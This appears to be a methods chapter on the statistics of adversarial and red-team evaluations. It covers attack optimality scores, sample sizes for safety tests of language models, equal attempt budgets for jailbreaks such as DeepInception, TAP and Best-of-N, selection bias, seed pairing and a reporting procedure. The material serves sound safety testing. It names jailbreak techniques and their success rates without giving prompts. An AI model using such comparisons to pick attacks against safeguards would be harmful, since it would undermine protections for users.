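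Researchers often compare attacks on image classifiers by the budget needed for a fixed effect, usually the median change that fools the model. Suppose attack A fools the model on 55% of images with a change of 2/255 per pixel but fails on the rest at any budget, while attack B fools it on every image with a change of 6/255. A is stronger by median change (2/255 against 6/255), but B is stronger by success rate at a fixed budget of 8/255 (100% against 55%).

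Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, avoid choosing a single point by using the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. They combine all the attacks they tested into one ideal attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. An attack's score is then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{ideal}}}$$

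where $\rho_0$ is the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the ideal attack has fooled the model on every image, and $A$ the area under each curve up to that budget. A score of 1 means that the attack always matched the best known result, and 0 means that it never succeeded within $\varepsilon_0$. The ideal attack is only the best found so far, so an attack's score can fall when someone adds a stronger competitor. The measure also requires a budget in one unit. It can't compare a change in pixel values with a change in camera angle.

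### How many runs a difference needs

If one attack succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and another in 60 of 100, the difference is 10 percentage points. For independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.07$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, or about ±14 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 4 points in favour of the first attack to 24 in favour of the second. An evaluator would need nearly 390 runs per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

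An attack that fails in all 30 independent runs could still have a true success rate near 10%. If the rate is 9.5%, the chance of seeing no successes is $0.905^{30}$, or about 5%. When no run succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. The table gives the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers produces none during a test. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets in Kaur's review has 2,100.

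| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost none against 1 in 10,000. It sets an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. Comparing two models takes many more prompts than setting such a limit. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%.

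These calculations assume independent trials, but test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a model tends to respond similarly to all the prompts in a family. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

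The evaluator also has to state what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per prompt has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to a user. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply has completed one trial, because the messages aren't independent.

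A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would probably have worked on an unsafe agent. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure leaves those odds unchanged. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the weakness, and notes that laboratories build such models but almost never publish the result. For a driving agent, the equivalent would be to run the attack on an undefended version as well.

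### Repeated attempts and equal budgets

If an attack has a 5% chance of success per attempt on every case, 20 independent attempts on a case succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the attack instead always works on one case in 20 and never on the others, its average success rate is also 5%, but 20 attempts per case still succeed on only 5% of cases.

Real results tend to lie in between. Nguyen and colleagues found that DeepInception succeeded against Vicuna on 32% of requests with one reply and 66% with five, according to the Qwen3 judge. Five independent attempts with the same chance of success on every request would have given 85%. Measuring success after 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts is therefore better than calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

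The number of attempts each attack gets can change which one has the higher success rate. In the original test on Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time and the rewriting attack 64%, but the rewriting attack ran five separate searches with up to five revisions each. When DeepInception got five replies and the rewriting attack got one search of up to five revisions, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal on Llama 3.1 8B. TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls to the model (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%).

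Attacks that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation. Rewriting and PAIR also call models to revise prompts and judge replies, and gradient attacks need backward passes through the network. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes together and stop every attack after 2,000 passes per image. Implementation details still had large effects. With a limit on the sum of the pixel changes, the original version of Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10. A version in another library scored 26%, because it restarted the search five times at each limit and ran out of passes before it could try smaller limits.

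On ImageNet, under two other kinds of budget, the original scored 36% and 39%, while a third library's version scored 96% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its search score and the library's version used DLR, which may explain much of the gap. A comparison that gives only an attack's name can therefore leave out the search score, even when it affects the result most.

For control agents, an adversary that trains for a million steps and a gradient attack that needs no training before the test can both be realistic, but the evaluator should report how much search each one used alongside the damage it caused.

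### Choosing the best of many attacks

Suppose an agent's return has a standard deviation of 100 points, and an evaluator tries 100 attacks that have no effect, each for ten episodes. The average return over ten episodes has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{10}$, or 32 points. The lowest of 100 such averages lies about 2.5 standard errors below the true mean, so the best attack will seem to reduce the return by about 79 points.

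Retesting the chosen attack on fresh runs fixes this, because a useless attack will then show an average drop of zero. With 100 fresh episodes, the standard error of the attacked mean is 10 points, so an apparent effect of 79 points would almost certainly disappear.

Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent in their 2021 study and reported the lowest return, which can exaggerate an attack's strength by chance. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return without an attack had a standard deviation of 542 over 50 episodes. If each adversary were scored over 50 episodes, the best of 100 useless ones would appear to lower the return by about 190 points, compared with a measured drop of over 2,500. The bias matters much more when two attacks differ by a hundred points or so, especially if one team tried 200 versions of its own attack and only one of a competitor's.

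Choosing an attack and reporting its success rate on the same requests also inflates that rate. If 100 jailbreak templates each work half the time and an evaluator tests all of them on 100 requests, the highest-scoring template will appear to work about 62% of the time, assuming independent results. Chouldechova and colleagues separate rates measured on the requests used to choose the attack from rates measured on new ones, and a comparison shouldn't mix the two.

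An evaluator who tests 20 useless attacks at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple tests when a study compares many methods on many tasks. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests.

None of this applies to a single misclassified image from a deterministic classifier. An attacker may search as long as the budget allows and keep the best result, as with AutoAttack.

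### Seeds, trained agents and bad runs

Random numbers determine where a simulated car starts and how other vehicles behave. If an evaluator runs two attacks with the same seeds, both face the same traffic, and part of the luck cancels out in the difference. When the two sets of returns vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \text{SE}_{\text{independent}} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

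With a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the error by about two thirds, and an evaluator would need ten times as many independent runs to get the same precision. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between two government policies in a simulated economy. In one comparison of 44 runs, the estimated change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis showed a clear effect.

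Pairing also works for success counts. In the earlier example, the first attack had 50 successes and the second had 60. If both attacks ran on the same 100 cases, with only the second succeeding on 15 of them and only the first on 5, the interval for the difference narrows from about ±14 points to ±8.5.

Pairing may help less for attacks that quickly change what the agent does, because the two runs then lead to different situations. It doesn't help if the correlation between the paired results is zero, and it makes the estimate worse if the correlation is negative. The evaluator can calculate this correlation from the paired runs.

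Agents trained by the same method with different seeds can differ greatly in skill and robustness, and running more episodes doesn't reduce this uncertainty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 agents with each method, without attacks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two agents, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three agents was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to have similar results.

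Suppose an evaluator runs 50 episodes on each of five agents, and half of the variance in return comes from differences between agents. Under the correction for families of prompts, the 250 episodes are worth about ten independent ones. Training more agents would help far more than running more episodes. *RoAd-RL* ran 120 episodes for each combination of attack, defence and budget, but used only one trained agent per method and task, so its rankings describe those particular agents. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained at least 15 agents per method for some tasks and showed the spread. For others, they trained 11 and reported the agent with the median return under the strongest attack.

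An average return can also hide rare, very low returns. If one attack leaves every run at 700 points, and another leaves 90% of runs at 800 and the rest at −200, both average 700. The average of the worst 10% of runs, called conditional value at risk, is 700 for the first attack and −200 for the second. Estimating this measure takes many runs, since the worst 10% of 40 runs is only four. The usual formula for a confidence interval is also unreliable when returns are this uneven. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed runs and records how much the result varies.

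"Worst case" can also refer to the worst attack condition. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained agents to cross a grid without blocking each other. For three training seeds, average success under attack was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%. In the worst condition tested, it was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. The worst cases differ by almost 12 points, although the averages are within 0.5 points of each other. A minimum is noisier than an average and tends to be too low, so the evaluator should retest the worst condition as well.

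### A reporting procedure

1. Before the search, define the harmful event, the threshold, the set of cases and what counts as one trial.
2. Give every attack the same perturbation budget and the same limit on queries or episodes. Publish any other computation separately.
3. Let each attack use whatever search score works best, and record how many versions were tried.
4. Choose one version of each attack, then test it on fresh cases. Use the same cases and seeds for all attacks, for random noise and for the agent without an attack, and allow each the same number of attempts.
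5. Repeat the test on several independently trained agents if the claim is about a training method, and show the results for each agent.
6. Calculate every score for every attack, including the scores it didn't optimise.
7. Publish the counts, the intervals, and both the average and the worst runs. If a judge decides what counts as success, check a sample of its verdicts for each attack by hand.
8. If no attack succeeds, publish the upper limit on the success rate, and show that the same attacks work on an agent known to be vulnerable.

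The table below applies steps 4 and 6 to an invented driving agent, with 200 fresh runs per row. The intervals are approximate and treat the runs as independent.

| Attack, by search score | Mean confidence drop (higher = stronger) | Actions changed (higher = stronger) | Mean return (lower = stronger) | Runs with a collision (higher = stronger) | Attack gain in collisions, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
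| No attack | 0 | 0% | 900 | 4 (2%) | – |
| Random noise | 0.02 | 9% | 890 | 6 (3%) | 1 ± 3 |
| Confidence drop | **0.52** | 14% | 810 | **38 (19%)** | 17 ± 6 |
| Actions changed | 0.12 | **61%** | 640 | 10 (5%) | 3 ± 4 |
| Return | 0.21 | 33% | **350** | 8 (4%) | 2 ± 3 |

Each of the three attacks ranks first on the score it optimised, but only the attack on detector confidence clearly increases collisions, even though it has the smallest effect on return. The attack on return makes the car wait at junctions until time runs out, and the attack on actions makes it jerk the wheel without leaving its lane.
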